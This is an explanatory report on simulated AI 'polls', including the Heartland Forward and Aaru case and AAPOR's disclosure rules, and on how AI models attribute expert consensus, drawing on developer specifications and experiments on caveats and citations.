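Shor and colleagues think that combining models with traditional surveys is more promising than replacing the surveys. Statisticians have a standard way to do this. The company polls a random sample of n real residents and creates a simulated counterpart for each of them. It also simulates a much larger set of residents, with the same kind of profile and the same prompt. The corrected estimate is

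h + w(S − s),

where h is support in the real sample, s is support among those people's simulated counterparts, and S is support in the large simulated set. The number w, usually between 0 and 1, sets how much the simulation counts.

Suppose the company polls 400 residents and 56% support the revised charge. Support is 67% among their simulated counterparts and 66% among the 10,000 simulated residents in the large set. With w = 1, the estimate is 56 + (66 − 67) = 55%. The simulation is about 11 points too favourable, but that bias is in both S and s, so the subtraction removes it. The remaining 1-point difference suggests that the 400 people polled happened to be slightly more favourable than the city as a whole.

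The correction therefore protects against a biased model, provided that the real sample is sound and the large set represents the same population. Whether it also saves money depends on how well simulated answers track individual people's. If r is the correlation between the two, the large set is big enough and the company chooses the best value of w, then n real interviews are as informative as

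n / (1 − r²)

interviews would be without the simulation. At r = 0.7, the 400 interviews are worth about 784. At r = 0.20, the average in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, they are worth about 417, so all the work of simulating 10,000 residents would save the council 17 interviews.

A bad choice of w can make the estimate less precise than the poll alone. At w = 1, every disagreement between a person and their simulated counterpart adds noise, so if they often disagree, the company would do better to ignore the simulation. The company can estimate r and a suitable w from the 400 pairs of answers, but only after interviewing the 400 people.

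## What happens when simulated polls are presented as public opinion?

When someone presents a simulated poll as public opinion, readers may believe that thousands of real people answered the question. The council in the first invented city knows that its 10,000 extra residents are simulated, but someone who reads "66% of residents support the revised charge" in a local newspaper does not. Something similar happened in March 2026, when a US think tank released a "poll" of simulated Americans and a news site reported one of the results as what people think.

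### The maternal health "poll"

The think tank Heartland Forward wants to halve the number of American women who die from pregnancy or childbirth. It commissioned the company Aaru to study public attitudes. Heartland Forward's *Maternal Health Poll* (2026), a short summary of the results, reports that 88% of Americans view maternal mortality as a serious problem and 78.8% support more federal funding to address it. It also reports that nearly 60% of "respondents" have had complications in pregnancy or childbirth, or are close to someone who has, although the respondents were simulations and had no such experiences.

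In a note at the end, Heartland Forward says Aaru works by "simulating thousands of individuals built from real demographic and behavioral data". The note doesn't mention AI. In it, Heartland Forward describes traditional polling as sampling a small dataset, then says Aaru expands "that dataset", so a reader could easily think Aaru had interviewed some people first. The summary gives no sample size, dates or question wording.

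On March 19, the news site Axios published an interview with Olivia Walton, who founded Heartland Forward's maternal health centre. Weatherby and Recht report in *This Is What Will Ruin Public Opinion Polling for Good* that the story cited Aaru's findings without mentioning that they came from a simulation. Axios later described Aaru as "an AI simulation research firm" and added an editor's note about the change, but did not say that Aaru had surveyed no one. The corrected story, *Olivia Walton* (2026), still presents the findings as showing that "a majority of people trust their own doctors and nurses". Heartland Forward's figures were 52.6% for physicians and 52.1% for nurses, so a three-point error could have turned both majorities into minorities.

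A second story, Axios' *Heartland Forward targets maternal mortality — but Arkansas lags* (2026), appeared twelve days after the first. It attributes the 88% figure to the think tank and mentions neither Aaru nor a simulation. It also repeats the finding that awareness is lowest in the communities most affected. Simulated respondents often get such comparisons between groups wrong.

In July the same campaign released a poll of real people. Axios' *Poll* (2026) reports that 77% of voters thought maternal health in America needed to improve, based on KAConsulting's survey of 1,001 registered voters between July 12 and 16, with a margin of error of three points. This result can't confirm or refute Aaru's 88%, because the questions and populations differed. But readers can check how KAConsulting got its figure, while the second March story gave them no way of knowing that "88% of Americans" came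 from a simulation.

### Simulated voters in campaigns

Campaigns could use similar tools before the November 2026 midterms, but it's unclear how many did, since campaigns have little reason to publish their research. *Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) sets out when a political party could reasonably use a simulated focus group. In a real focus group, a moderator leads a discussion, typically among six to ten people. Parties use these groups to learn how voters reason and to try out messages.

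Novelli and colleagues advise a party to consider its purpose first. A party that wants to see how people form and defend their views in conversation needs real people, however low the stakes, because simulated participants tend to be too agreeable, drift from their assigned characters and leave out minority views. A party that only wants to compare messages has more freedom to use simulations, depending on how much harm a wrong answer could do.

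| Purpose | What the party should use |
|---|---|
| Understanding how voters form their views | Real people, with AI only assisting |
| Comparing messages for internal discussion | Simulated voters, even ones with little basis in real data |
| Comparing messages for limited, reversible decisions | Simulated voters based on real data, ideally checked with people |
| Comparing messages for paid advertising or targeting | Simulated voters checked with people, then real groups or experiments before launch |

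In their example, a party has three possible messages for swing voters. Simulated voters respond well to the first, less well to the second and hardly at all to the third. The party uses these results only to shorten its list, then holds three sessions with real swing voters before spending more money.

The rules are sensible, but they rely on the party to judge the stakes honestly. Novelli and colleagues themselves expect strategists under pressure to choose whatever is fastest, and they worry that staff will gradually lose the skill of interpreting real conversations. They also warn of "results shopping", in which a faction commissions simulations until one supports its position. Shor and colleagues found that reordering the facts in a prompt can shift support by 10 points or more, which suggests that a faction could easily do this by trying several prompts and circulating only the most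 favourable result.

Parties sometimes leak focus-group findings to win internal arguments. They could leak simulated findings too, and a journalist who receives a leaked percentage may not learn that it came from a simulation. In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), the political communication researcher Jennifer Stromer-Galley worries that leaders will ask AI what the public thinks and then repeat the answer to the public. If a party leader announces that "most people want this", voters may change their beliefs about what other people think, even if they never see the simulation. Stromer-Galley raises this as a concern, not as something researchers have measured.

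### Fabrication is different

In August 2026, Median Strategies, which had presented itself as a polling firm, admitted that it had made up its results. One of its "polls" had Francesca Hong leading David Crowley by 23 points in Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor, which Crowley won by half a point. Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America* (2026) groups the case with deepfakes and other AI-generated content, but doesn't report that a model produced the numbers.

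A simulated poll can be wrong, but if its procedure is published, others can repeat it and compare the results with real polls. An invented figure has no procedure to test. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), a professional body for pollsters, makes the same distinction in its ethics code, which forbids fabrication outright but allows AI-generated responses if researchers identify them.

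Weatherby and Recht blur this distinction when they call Aaru's findings "made up". They have a point about unlabelled simulations, because readers of those, like readers of an invented poll, falsely believe that people gave these answers. A clearly labelled simulation doesn't create that belief, even if its percentages are inaccurate.

### Is a simulation a poll?

Critics say a simulation can't be a poll because it gathers no new information about people. For this reason, the poll aggregator 50+1 (also known as FiftyPlusOne) excludes simulated results from its averages, including those that mix simulated and real respondents. It also worries that if companies build simulations from old polls, and later polls include simulated answers, actual opinion could gradually disappear from the data.

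Defenders reply that a simulation is a prediction, and that clients should judge it by its accuracy, cost and speed. Heartland Forward makes part of this case in its note, calling Aaru's data "exceptionally accurate" and claiming wider reach than traditional polling. Pollsters also use statistical models, so using a model can't be the whole difference. When pollsters weight younger respondents more heavily, for example, they are adjusting answers that people gave, and a fully simulated poll has no such answers.

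Saving money is a weaker reason to simulate polls than it seems. Online panels of real people are still fairly cheap, as Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, an AAPOR task force report. Simulation would save the most money on people who are expensive to reach, but the task force expects it to be less accurate for those people.

Speed is a stronger argument for simulated polls. In *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* (2026), Allen Porter describes a campaign manager who, the morning after a debate, asks a model what undecided voters think. The answer arrives within minutes and may be right, but Porter objects that "no voter actually gave it".

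### A question nobody has asked yet

The two sides disagree most clearly when an issue is new. Suppose two cities have the same mix of residents and similar local news coverage, and both councils announce that money from the congestion charge will pay for a stadium. In the first city, bus drivers have been telling passengers that the stadium will mean fewer buses, but nobody has written about these conversations. Only 40% of residents there support the plan, compared with 60% in the second city.

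Random polls of 1,000 people in each city would almost certainly show the difference. A company that simulates both cities from the same kinds of profiles, with the same model and prompt, would get about the same result for each. If that result were 50%, it would be off by 10 points in both. The critics are right that a model's output can't reflect conversations that appear in neither its training text nor its prompt, and a better model would have the same limit.

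The defenders could still be right that a prediction is useful. Suppose a company has forecast opinion on many new local issues before anyone polled them, and its typical error was 8 points. A forecast of 80% support would be a good sign that most residents are in favour, but a forecast of 53% would be little help in telling which side has a majority. A council that has to decide the same day might reasonably want such a forecast.

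But the company can only know its typical error on those new issues if someone polls them afterwards. It can't rely on its accuracy on old questions, since even a carefully built simulation did worst on recent events. Rothschild and colleagues also warn against assuming that good performance on one task will carry over to another. So judging simulations by their accuracy, as defenders propose, requires continued real polling.

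*Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) tests whether simulated citizens change their opinions as people do. Its hypothetical example is a government agency that gives 10,000 simulated citizens balanced arguments about a new tax and measures how their opinions shift. The researchers checked this approach against data from America in One Room, which surveyed people before and after they received balanced information. They put 72 questions to 526 simulated participants, and no model changed its answers in the way people had. This matters for new issues because many residents will be hearing the arguments for the first time. The test doesn't cover some other things that make an issue new, such as a rumour or a sudden event.

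Novelli and colleagues similarly advise campaigns to go back to real groups when a new issue emerges, and then to reconsider what the simulation is good for.

If a simulation is a prediction, a company that sells one loses nothing by calling it a prediction. Calling it a "poll" adds only the false suggestion that somebody surveyed people.

### What pollsters say and what they must disclose

The Pew Research Center doesn't publish simulated opinion. Deane (2026) writes in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* that only real people answer the center's surveys, and that its reports will describe any meaningful use of AI in the research. Pew does test simulated respondents, but only to learn how well they work.

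In Pew Research Center's *Q&A*, its head of methods, Courtney Kennedy, accepts that AI may become better at imitating people's answers. Kennedy would still object to simulated polls, because real polls also give the public a voice and tell leaders about the hardships people face. Although a random poll of 1,000 people in a city of half a million doesn't hear from the other 499,000, every resident had a chance of being chosen, and those who were chosen could give an answer that nobody expected.

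AAPOR's members amended their code in June 2026. Under AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), "poll" and "survey" imply that the data come primarily from human respondents, and researchers should not use either word for data created by AI. They may still publish simulated results, but when they do, they must disclose:

- that AI generated the responses, and how;
- how many responses came from humans, and, if the sample is mixed, that not all participants were human;
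- which tasks AI performed, and how researchers checked its work;
- the limitations of the AI tools.

They must also give the usual details, such as the sponsor, dates and question wording.

For the council's corrected estimate, the company polled 400 residents and simulated 10,000 more. Under the code, it would have to report 400 human responses and could not claim a sample of 10,400. It is less clear whether the company could call the result a poll, because the code doesn't define "primarily". Most of the responses are simulated, but the company used the 400 real answers to correct them.

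Rothschild and colleagues also object to the term "synthetic sample", since nobody has sampled anything, and prefer "synthetic responses". AAPOR's March draft of the new code used "synthetic samples" in its definition of participants, but the June version uses "synthetic responses". The task force considers replacing respondents the riskiest of the main uses of AI in surveys. It says the field hasn't agreed on when, if ever, AI-generated responses can stand in for human ones.

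Heartland Forward's summary, published three months before the code was amended, would fall well short of the new version. AAPOR expects all opinion researchers to follow the code, but only members pledge to do so, and it doesn't govern journalists or chatbots. One of the code's older kinds of duty could still help. Members promise to correct misrepresentations of their data, including those by clients, in a forum as similar as possible to the original. If a client called a simulation a poll, a member company would have to correct the claim publicly, rather than leave it to a note at the end of a document.

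### Do readers notice the label?

In AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026), a survey of 1,036 American adults, 71% said that for information to count as factual, it was extremely or very important that it come with an explanation of how it was gathered. Only 21% said the same about agreeing with the information. But the survey asked what people value and didn't show them a simulated poll. People who want to know the method may still skip the line that describes it.

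Even an attentive reader could misunderstand the label that Axios added, "an AI simulation research firm," because it describes the company rather than the numbers, and such a firm might also interview people.

An experiment could test how readers interpret simulated polls by showing three groups the claim that 88% of Americans see maternal mortality as a serious problem. The first group would read that the figure came from a poll of 1,001 adults, the second that it came from "an AI simulation research firm", and the third that it came from a computer simulation and that the company interviewed nobody. All three groups would then estimate how many people had answered the question and what percentage of Americans actually hold this view.

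If the first two groups gave similar estimates of how many people had answered, Axios's correction would not have given readers the information they most needed. The third group might understand from the label that nobody had answered and still estimate 88%, perhaps because they trusted the simulation or already found that figure plausible.

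## What should a model say about its own answer and a documented consensus?

A model should make clear whose view it is giving, and should claim a consensus only if it can name the survey or review that found one. Without such a source, it can still answer and give its reasons, but it shouldn't add that "most experts agree". Developers' published guidance includes many parts of this rule but doesn't explicitly distinguish a model's own synthesis from a documented consensus.

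### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current version on October 29, 2026. One of the spec's five underlying values is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. 林's Chinese-language article *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (2026) adds that models should answer objectively by default. Users and developers can ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model shouldn't guess which one they would like. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the new text.

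Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version of the Model Spec with the old one and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The wording discussed here comes from the version OpenAI (2025) published in October 2025, and some sentences may have changed since.

That version treats facts, tastes and moral questions differently. On a factual question, such as whether the Earth is flat, the model should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On a matter of taste, it can simply chat. On a moral question such as euthanasia, it should generally describe laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a side, though it should state clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong. The question "Is a congestion charge a good idea?" mixes facts with values, so it doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories.

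Where people disagree, OpenAI wants the model to describe the significant views fairly and give each one attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". But a widely accepted view can have little evidence behind it. Suppose 70% of residents believe that a congestion charge would only push cars into side streets, while nearly every study of similar cities found that traffic fell overall. The residents' view would get most of the reply if the model went by acceptance, but only a sentence or two if it went by evidence. It is also unclear whether "acceptance" means acceptance by the public or by specialists, so a reader can't tell what the proportions of a reply represent.

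One of OpenAI's examples shows how false balance could arise. A user asks whether the government should raise taxes on the wealthy. The approved reply gives one paragraph to the arguments for and one to the arguments against, then mentions the trade-offs. It doesn't include how many voters or economists hold either view, and a reader could take equal space for equal support. OpenAI does reject false neutrality where there is no valid opposing view, so the model should answer with a plain yes when asked whether tall people should be allowed to play sports. A question on which opinion splits 80 to 20 falls between the two examples. The model could add a poll result to the two paragraphs without taking a side.

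Other examples contain claims of consensus with no source. When a user insists that the Earth is flat, the approved reply appeals to "the consensus among scientists". Few people would need a citation for that, but a model could use the same phrase about a policy on which economists are divided. OpenAI also wants models to express uncertainty about whether they are conscious, which it believes reflects the current scientific consensus, but it doesn't name a survey or review.

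In another example, a user asks whether to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder. OpenAI rejects a reply that begins by calling adoption "often considered the better choice". It objects that the tone is too moralistic, not that the reply fails to say who considers adoption better.

OpenAI comes closer to making the distinction when it discusses opinions. It says a model should present its opinions as subjective and, if a user insists that it pick a side, point out that its answer isn't necessarily its developer's view. This could stop the resident from thinking that OpenAI supports the congestion charge, but not from thinking that most people or most experts do.

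The general rules on honesty might fill part of the gap. Under OpenAI's rules, a model lies by omission if it deliberately withholds information that would materially change a user's understanding. If the resident replies, "Good to know that the experts are behind it", a model that doesn't correct this impression could be breaking this rule. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* add that an update in August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. A question that begins "Since every economist opposes the charge…" has an unsupported premise unless there is evidence of every economist's view.

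### Why expressing uncertainty isn't enough

OpenAI's guidance on uncertainty covers a different problem. It ranks possible answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. A model that follows this ranking should stop hedging once it is sure enough.

Suppose these five outcomes are worth 1, 0.8, 0, −1 and −2 points. These scores are invented, but they follow OpenAI's order. If p is the probability that the model is right, the expected scores are

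confident answer: p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2

hedged answer: 0.8p − (1 − p) = 1.8p − 1.

The confident answer scores higher when the model's probability of being right is above about 83%. A model that is 90% sure that most economists favour congestion charges would therefore score best by saying so flatly (0.70 points against 0.62). The score doesn't depend on whether anybody has surveyed economists, so a reader of the flat statement can't tell whether it is a documented result or a good guess.

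Hedged wording can also confuse a model's confidence with the amount of agreement among experts. "I'm fairly sure that economists support it" describes the model's confidence, while "economists fairly strongly support it" describes how much economists agree. The two can differ, since a model could be almost certain that economists are evenly split.

### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's constitution for Claude contains similar advice, though Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules of action. Under the version Anthropic published in January 2026, Claude should offer balanced information on genuinely contested questions and generally not volunteer opinions on the most divisive ones. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even if some people won't like it.

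Anthropic also writes that seeking the truth can require disagreeing with experts. That is reasonable, since experts are sometimes wrong, but it makes it more important to distinguish Claude's synthesis from expert consensus. If Claude concludes that a charge won't reduce traffic while most transport researchers think it will, a user who takes the answer for expert opinion will get the experts' position backwards. Claude would need to give both its own conclusion and the researchers'.

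Neither Anthropic's passages on honesty and balance nor OpenAI's set a standard of evidence for the words "most experts agree".

### Wikipedia's rule

Wikipedia does have such a standard. Under its guideline on reliable sources, an editor who writes that all or most scientists or scholars hold a view must cite a reliable source that directly says so. Otherwise, the editor should attribute opinions to the particular people who hold them. An editor who finds that eight of the ten papers they read support congestion charges can't write "most experts support congestion charges", because that conclusion would be the editor's own, even if it were right.

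Chatbots can easily break this Wikipedia rule. A model might fetch six articles, find that five are favourable and write that "economists broadly agree". Under the rule, it could write that five of the six articles it found were favourable, or name two of the economists and explain what each thinks. Both versions are true and don't claim to describe the whole profession.

Wikipedia's rule would allow an editor to cite a respected textbook for the claim that most economists support road pricing, even if the textbook doesn't explain how its author knows. This is a weakness, because a claim that nobody can trace to a count isn't a documented consensus. A chatbot should look for a survey first. If it finds only the textbook, it can attribute the claim: "According to this textbook, most economists support road pricing."

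Because Wikipedia articles are public, other editors can also challenge an unsupported sentence and remove it. Usually only one person reads a chatbot's reply, and that person asked because they didn't know the answer.

### Showing the range of views, or matching it

Some researchers want to change the answers themselves to reflect more than one view. Sorensen and colleagues' 2024 roadmap, which *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* summarises, sets out several ways to do this.

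A model could present the whole range of acceptable answers. Researchers call this Overton pluralism, after the "Overton window", the range of opinions a society regards as acceptable at a given time. For the congestion charge, a reply might cover the effects on air quality, shops, buses and low-paid drivers. This would correct a reader who thought everyone agreed. But someone must still decide which views are acceptable, and the reply wouldn't show how many people hold each one.

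A steerable model adopts a perspective when the user asks for it. The resident could ask how a night-shift cleaner might see the charge, and would then know whose view the reply was meant to represent. The reply would still be the model's idea of what a cleaner might think, since no cleaner had answered.

A distributional model gives each answer as often as people do. In the first invented city, where the poll found 56% support, it would answer "yes" in 56% of conversations and "no" in 44%. If residents each asked once and took the reply for the majority view, about 44% of them would be wrong. A model that always answered "yes" would mislead nobody about which side had the majority, although it would not show how large the minority was. The distributional method would be even worse on a factual question, because if 30% of people believed something false, 30% of users would get the false answer.

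The model could instead give the whole distribution in each reply, such as "56% support the charge and 44% don't." That would help, but the reply would then be a report of public opinion, and the model would need a poll to support it.

Researchers have already built systems with these aims. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* describes modular pluralism, in which a main model works with several smaller ones, each trained on text from a different political or cultural community. Depending on the task, the main model summarises their contributions, chooses the most relevant one or combines their probabilities. The combination would resemble public opinion only if somebody weighted each community using population data.

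### Several voices on the screen

*Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, a research agenda from October 2026, proposes showing users several personas at once. It argues that a single, polished answer gives people little reason to compare views or look for gaps. In one mock-up, a Skeptic, an Optimist, a Fact Checker and a Philosopher respond to the same question side by side, and the user can change the number of personas and how much they differ.

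Some evidence suggests that answering in a single voice hides disagreement. The agenda cites research in which models simulated the positions of 277 professional philosophers and produced an artificial consensus on questions that divide them. Answering in several voices could at least show a user that a question is open.

Personas could also mislead readers in a new way. If three of the four favour the congestion charge, the resident might conclude that support is around 75%, even though one model would typically have written all four. The agenda warns that a biased set of personas could increase pressure to conform, and that a designer could use apparently diverse voices to steer people towards one conclusion. It bases this partly on a 2025 experiment in which groups of AI agents shifted people's opinions more than a single agent did. But it describes those agents as having distinct stances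 in one place and as a homogeneous group in another, so it is hard to tell whether their variety or their agreement caused the larger shift.

Many of the agenda's design ideas, such as a limit of three to five voices, come from multiplayer games. According to the agenda, researchers have mostly evaluated this kind of system with automated scores or expert ratings, and know little about what people do with it over time. One layout in the agenda, a main voice with dissenting ones available on request, would keep the answer easy to find. Whatever the layout, each voice needs a label such as "an argument a sceptic might make", and the interface shouldn't tally the voices.

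### A practical rule

Together, these documents suggest a rule for replies to questions on which people might disagree:

- Say whose view it is. It may be the model's own judgement, the view of a named person or organisation, or the result of a survey.
- To claim a consensus, name the population, the source, the date and the degree of agreement.
- If the model knows of no such source, it should say so or leave out the claim.
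- Keep popularity, expert agreement and truth apart.

The first part extends OpenAI's instruction to present opinions as subjective. It matters most when someone else has chosen the model's view. OpenAI lets developers tell a model to answer from one side of a debate, and notes that users may not know the developer has done this. A motorists' association could build an app that always argues against congestion charges, and a resident using it might mistake the association's position for general opinion.

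The second part combines Wikipedia's requirement for a direct source with the kind of detail that pollsters' disclosure rules require. For example, "Experts support the charge" becomes "in a survey this spring, 12 of 20 transport experts supported the charge". The degree of agreement need not be a percentage; for a climate finding, the model could quote the IPCC's label for agreement among its sources.

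The last part resolves the ambiguity in "acceptance and evidential support". A reply can report that 56% of residents and 60% of the experts are in favour, then separately explain what traffic measurements show.

The rule covers only claims about what a group of people thinks, and most replies contain few or none of those. Checking every factual claim would take much longer. If a reply contained 12 claims and each search took five seconds, checking them one after another would add a minute to the wait, and the developer would pay for every search. When a search isn't worth the time, the model can delete "most experts agree" and leave the rest of the answer as it was.

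OpenAI's advice on when to express uncertainty is a useful guide to when a search is worthwhile. Whether to search depends on whether the information would affect what the user does and how much harm a mistake could cause. A council officer citing the level of public support in a report needs the actual poll, but someone who is only curious probably doesn't.

### One question, three replies

Suppose a user asks, "Is it reasonable to ask people to give 1% of their income to fight global warming?" The Gallup World Poll mentioned earlier covered the closely related question of whether people would give 1% of their own household income.

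| Type of reply | Text |
|---|---|
| Bare answer | Yes. |
| Vague consensus | Yes, most experts agree that it's reasonable. |
| Following the rule | I think so, but that's my own judgement, and it depends on how you weigh the cost to poorer households. Many people say they'd do it: in the Gallup World Poll of 2021–22, 69% of people across 125 countries said they would give 1% of their household income each month. I don't know of a survey that asked experts whether this is reasonable. |

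The bare answer makes no false claim about anyone's opinion, but users could take it for the model's judgement, public opinion or expert opinion.

The vague reply is worse because it adds a claim about experts without specifying whether they are climate scientists, economists or philosophers, or how many of them answered. The Gallup poll can't support that claim, because Gallup asked the general public. Even if most experts do agree, the user can't check.

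The third reply separates the model's judgement from the poll result and includes the caveat that the model has no expert survey to cite. A developer that doesn't want its model to take sides on such questions could replace the reply's first sentence with the main arguments on each side, and the rest could stay the same.

This reply is much longer than "yes", and a user in a hurry may lose patience. OpenAI also warns against excessive qualifications. But the attribution can be short: "I think so, but that's my own judgement. In Gallup's 2021–22 poll across 125 countries, 69% said they'd do it." This version starts with the answer and still gives the population, source, date and degree of agreement. Experiments are needed to find out whether people notice such wording.

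The poll's latest interviews were also about four years old by December 2026, and people may feel differently after years of higher prices. The reply remains accurate because it gives the date and uses the past tense. In an example from OpenAI, a user asks for the population of Paraguay. The rejected reply names the 2022 census as its source but presents that figure as the population "currently". The approved reply searches the web first, then gives a recent estimate with its date and source.

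How quickly a poll becomes outdated depends on the subject. A four-year-old figure on willingness to pay for climate action may still be roughly right, while last month's poll on a congestion charge may be useless if the council has since announced that the revenue will pay for a stadium.

Quoting a majority might also pressure people to agree with it. The 69% figure shows that many people say they would give, but it doesn't show that asking them to give is fair, that they would really pay or that the money would do much good. A user who can't spare 1% of their income shouldn't feel that the majority's answer decides the question for them. So it's better for the model to give its own reasons before the figure, and to omit the figure if the user is only asking about their household budget.

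But if the model leaves the result out, it could miss a chance to correct a user who doubts that others would do their share. People in the same survey greatly underestimated how many others would contribute.

### When to leave consensus out

Many answers are better without any claim about consensus. "Experts agree that the capital of Australia is Canberra" wrongly suggests that somebody might reasonably disagree. Similarly, a model should just say that the Earth is round. If it applied the rule mechanically and told users that it knew of no survey of scientists on the question, it could do even more harm, because this form of false balance would create doubt where there is none.

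Giving reasons is often more useful than citing a consensus. In one of OpenAI's flat-Earth examples, the user objects that the horizon looks flat. The approved reply explains that the Earth is too large for its curve to be obvious from the ground, and that the hull of a departing ship disappears before its masts, which the user can check at the coast. In the other, the user insists that the Earth is flat, and the reply cites the scientific consensus that it isn't. That reply is polite, but it gives the user no evidence to examine, and someone who distrusts scientists has no reason to change their mind.

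The climate experiment by Czarnek and colleagues also suggests this, since conversations about people's own reservations weakened those reservations more than a message about the scientific consensus did.

The case for plain answers is weaker when users can't assess the reasons themselves. Someone who wants to know whether two medicines are safe together can't evaluate the clinical trials, so agreement among specialists may be the best evidence they can use. In such cases, the model should look for a systematic review or a formal statement and name it.

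Plain answers work less well on contested policies. A resident who asks whether a congestion charge is a good idea and hears only "yes" may tell a neighbour that experts support it. A better reply would describe what happened to traffic in cities that introduced a charge, then add, "I think it's worth trying if the money goes to buses, but that's my own view. In the latest city poll, 56% of residents were in favour."

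## Do labels, caveats and citations change how people read an answer?

Caveats and links change how much people trust an AI answer and how often they follow it, though not always for the better. Wording such as "that's my own view" is meant specifically to stop the resident from mistaking "yes" for the opinion of the city or of transport experts. None of the following experiments on AI answers measured whether it does, so they are only indirect evidence.

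### "I'm not sure, but…"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, compared two ways for an AI system to express doubt. They gave 404 people in the United States eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. One group worked without AI. The other three saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. In one of these groups, half the answers began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". In another, half began with impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". Everyone could also search the web.

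| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without caveats | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Only first-person doubt made a statistically significant difference in this comparison, but both kinds of caveat reduced reliance on the answers that included them. People said they had used the AI's answer 57% of the time when it included first-person doubt, compared with 73% when it didn't. For impersonal doubt, the figures were 63% and 80%.

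Impersonal doubt reduced agreement with individual answers more than first-person doubt did. Agreement fell from 84.7% to 70.9% with impersonal doubt and from 79.5% to 73.4% with first-person doubt, though the second drop could be due to chance. Perhaps "I'm not sure" made people warier of the whole system, including answers that expressed no doubt. People in the first-person group were also less willing to use the system in future.

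The caveats came with a random half of the answers, so they gave no clue about which ones were wrong. They helped because the AI was wrong half the time, and extra caution pays off with such a poor adviser. With impersonal doubt, accuracy rose by 15.2 points on questions the AI got wrong and fell by 11.7 points on those it got right. If the effects were the same for an AI that was right 90% of the time, the average change would be

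0.1 × 15.2 − 0.9 × 11.7 ≈ −9 points.

Developers therefore can't assume that adding a caveat to every answer would help.

Kim and colleagues also asked participants why they thought the system had expressed uncertainty. After first-person doubt, 20.7% blamed the AI's limitations, compared with 7.4% after impersonal doubt. Impersonal doubt more often led people to think that the question was hard or that the AI had found conflicting or unreliable information (51.5% compared with 41.3%), though that difference could be due to chance. The resident might therefore take "It's not clear whether the charge is a good idea" to mean that experts are divided, while "I'm not sure" describes only the model. The researchers didn't ask participants what they thought experts believed.

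### Misreading which side the AI took

A caveat can't work if people misunderstand the answer itself. In the belief-change experiment by Wu and colleagues, brief AI responses gave one source and one key fact, while detailed ones gave at least two of each, plus statistics. Hesitant responses used words such as "might", confident ones used words such as "clearly", and neutral ones used neither kind.

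On a 100-point scale, beliefs moved towards the AI's position by an average of 10.6 points after hesitant responses, 15.6 after neutral ones and 13.2 after confident ones. Extra detail added about 4 points.

Participants also had to identify which side the AI had taken, and they got it wrong 9.8% of the time. A guess between two sides is right half the time, so people may have been guessing in as many as 20% of cases. The error rate did not differ significantly with detail or tone, but it was higher among people who had been less sure of their own view.

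When participants misread which side the AI took, they moved away from its actual position 75% of the time, compared with 13% when they read it correctly. They also moved away more often when the AI's wording was hesitant (22.7% of cases) than with the other two tones (about 17.5%). If one reader in ten misses whether an answer was for or against a claim, some readers will probably also miss a short phrase about whose view it gives.

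### When "unsure" makes a false claim more believable

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment, begun in March 2023, that tested ChatGPT 3.5 as a fact-checker. The 2,159 American participants read 40 real political headlines, half of them true. Some also saw ChatGPT's answer to whether each headline was likely to be true. One group said whether they believed the headlines, and another said whether they would share them.

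ChatGPT labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines false and gave uncertain answers for the other two. It labeled three of the true headlines true and four false, and gave uncertain answers for the other 13. In its uncertain answers, ChatGPT often described the event as possible but added that it had no information on whether the event had happened.

People who saw ChatGPT's fact-checks were 9 percentage points more likely than a comparison group to believe false headlines that ChatGPT was unsure about, and 13 points less likely to believe true headlines that it had called false. An unsure verdict had no significant effect on belief in true headlines. Overall, ChatGPT's fact-checks did not help people tell true headlines from false ones, but human-written fact-checks that the researchers tested about a year later did help.

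The 9-point increase comes from only two headlines, and DeVerna and colleagues had not planned that analysis in advance. Dolan (2025) reports in *ChatGPT fact-checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds* that DeVerna also called this version of ChatGPT outdated. The result is still plausible, because participants saw 22 "false" verdicts and only three "true" ones, so "unsure" may have looked like mild support. Reading it that way would have made some sense, since 13 of the 15 headlines marked "unsure" were true.

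An honest caveat about missing surveys could mislead in a similar way. If a chatbot writes "I don't know of a survey that asked experts", one reader might think that experts disagree, while another might think they agree so clearly that nobody needed to ask.

### Links raise trust, even when they are bad

Like the interviewees who treated visible sources as proof, participants in an experiment by Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, trusted answers more when they had citations. The 303 participants asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers had no citations, one or five. Some participants got relevant citations, while others got citations chosen at random from earlier questions. Even answers with random citations were trusted more than those with none, though relevant citations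 increased trust further. People checked the citations on fewer than 10% of the answers that had any.

Readers trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. If they had read each citation as another source agreeing with the answer, five should have been more convincing, so they may have taken citations as a sign of quality instead. This is weak evidence about perceived consensus, because the citations were small numbers that showed a web address only when readers hovered over them.

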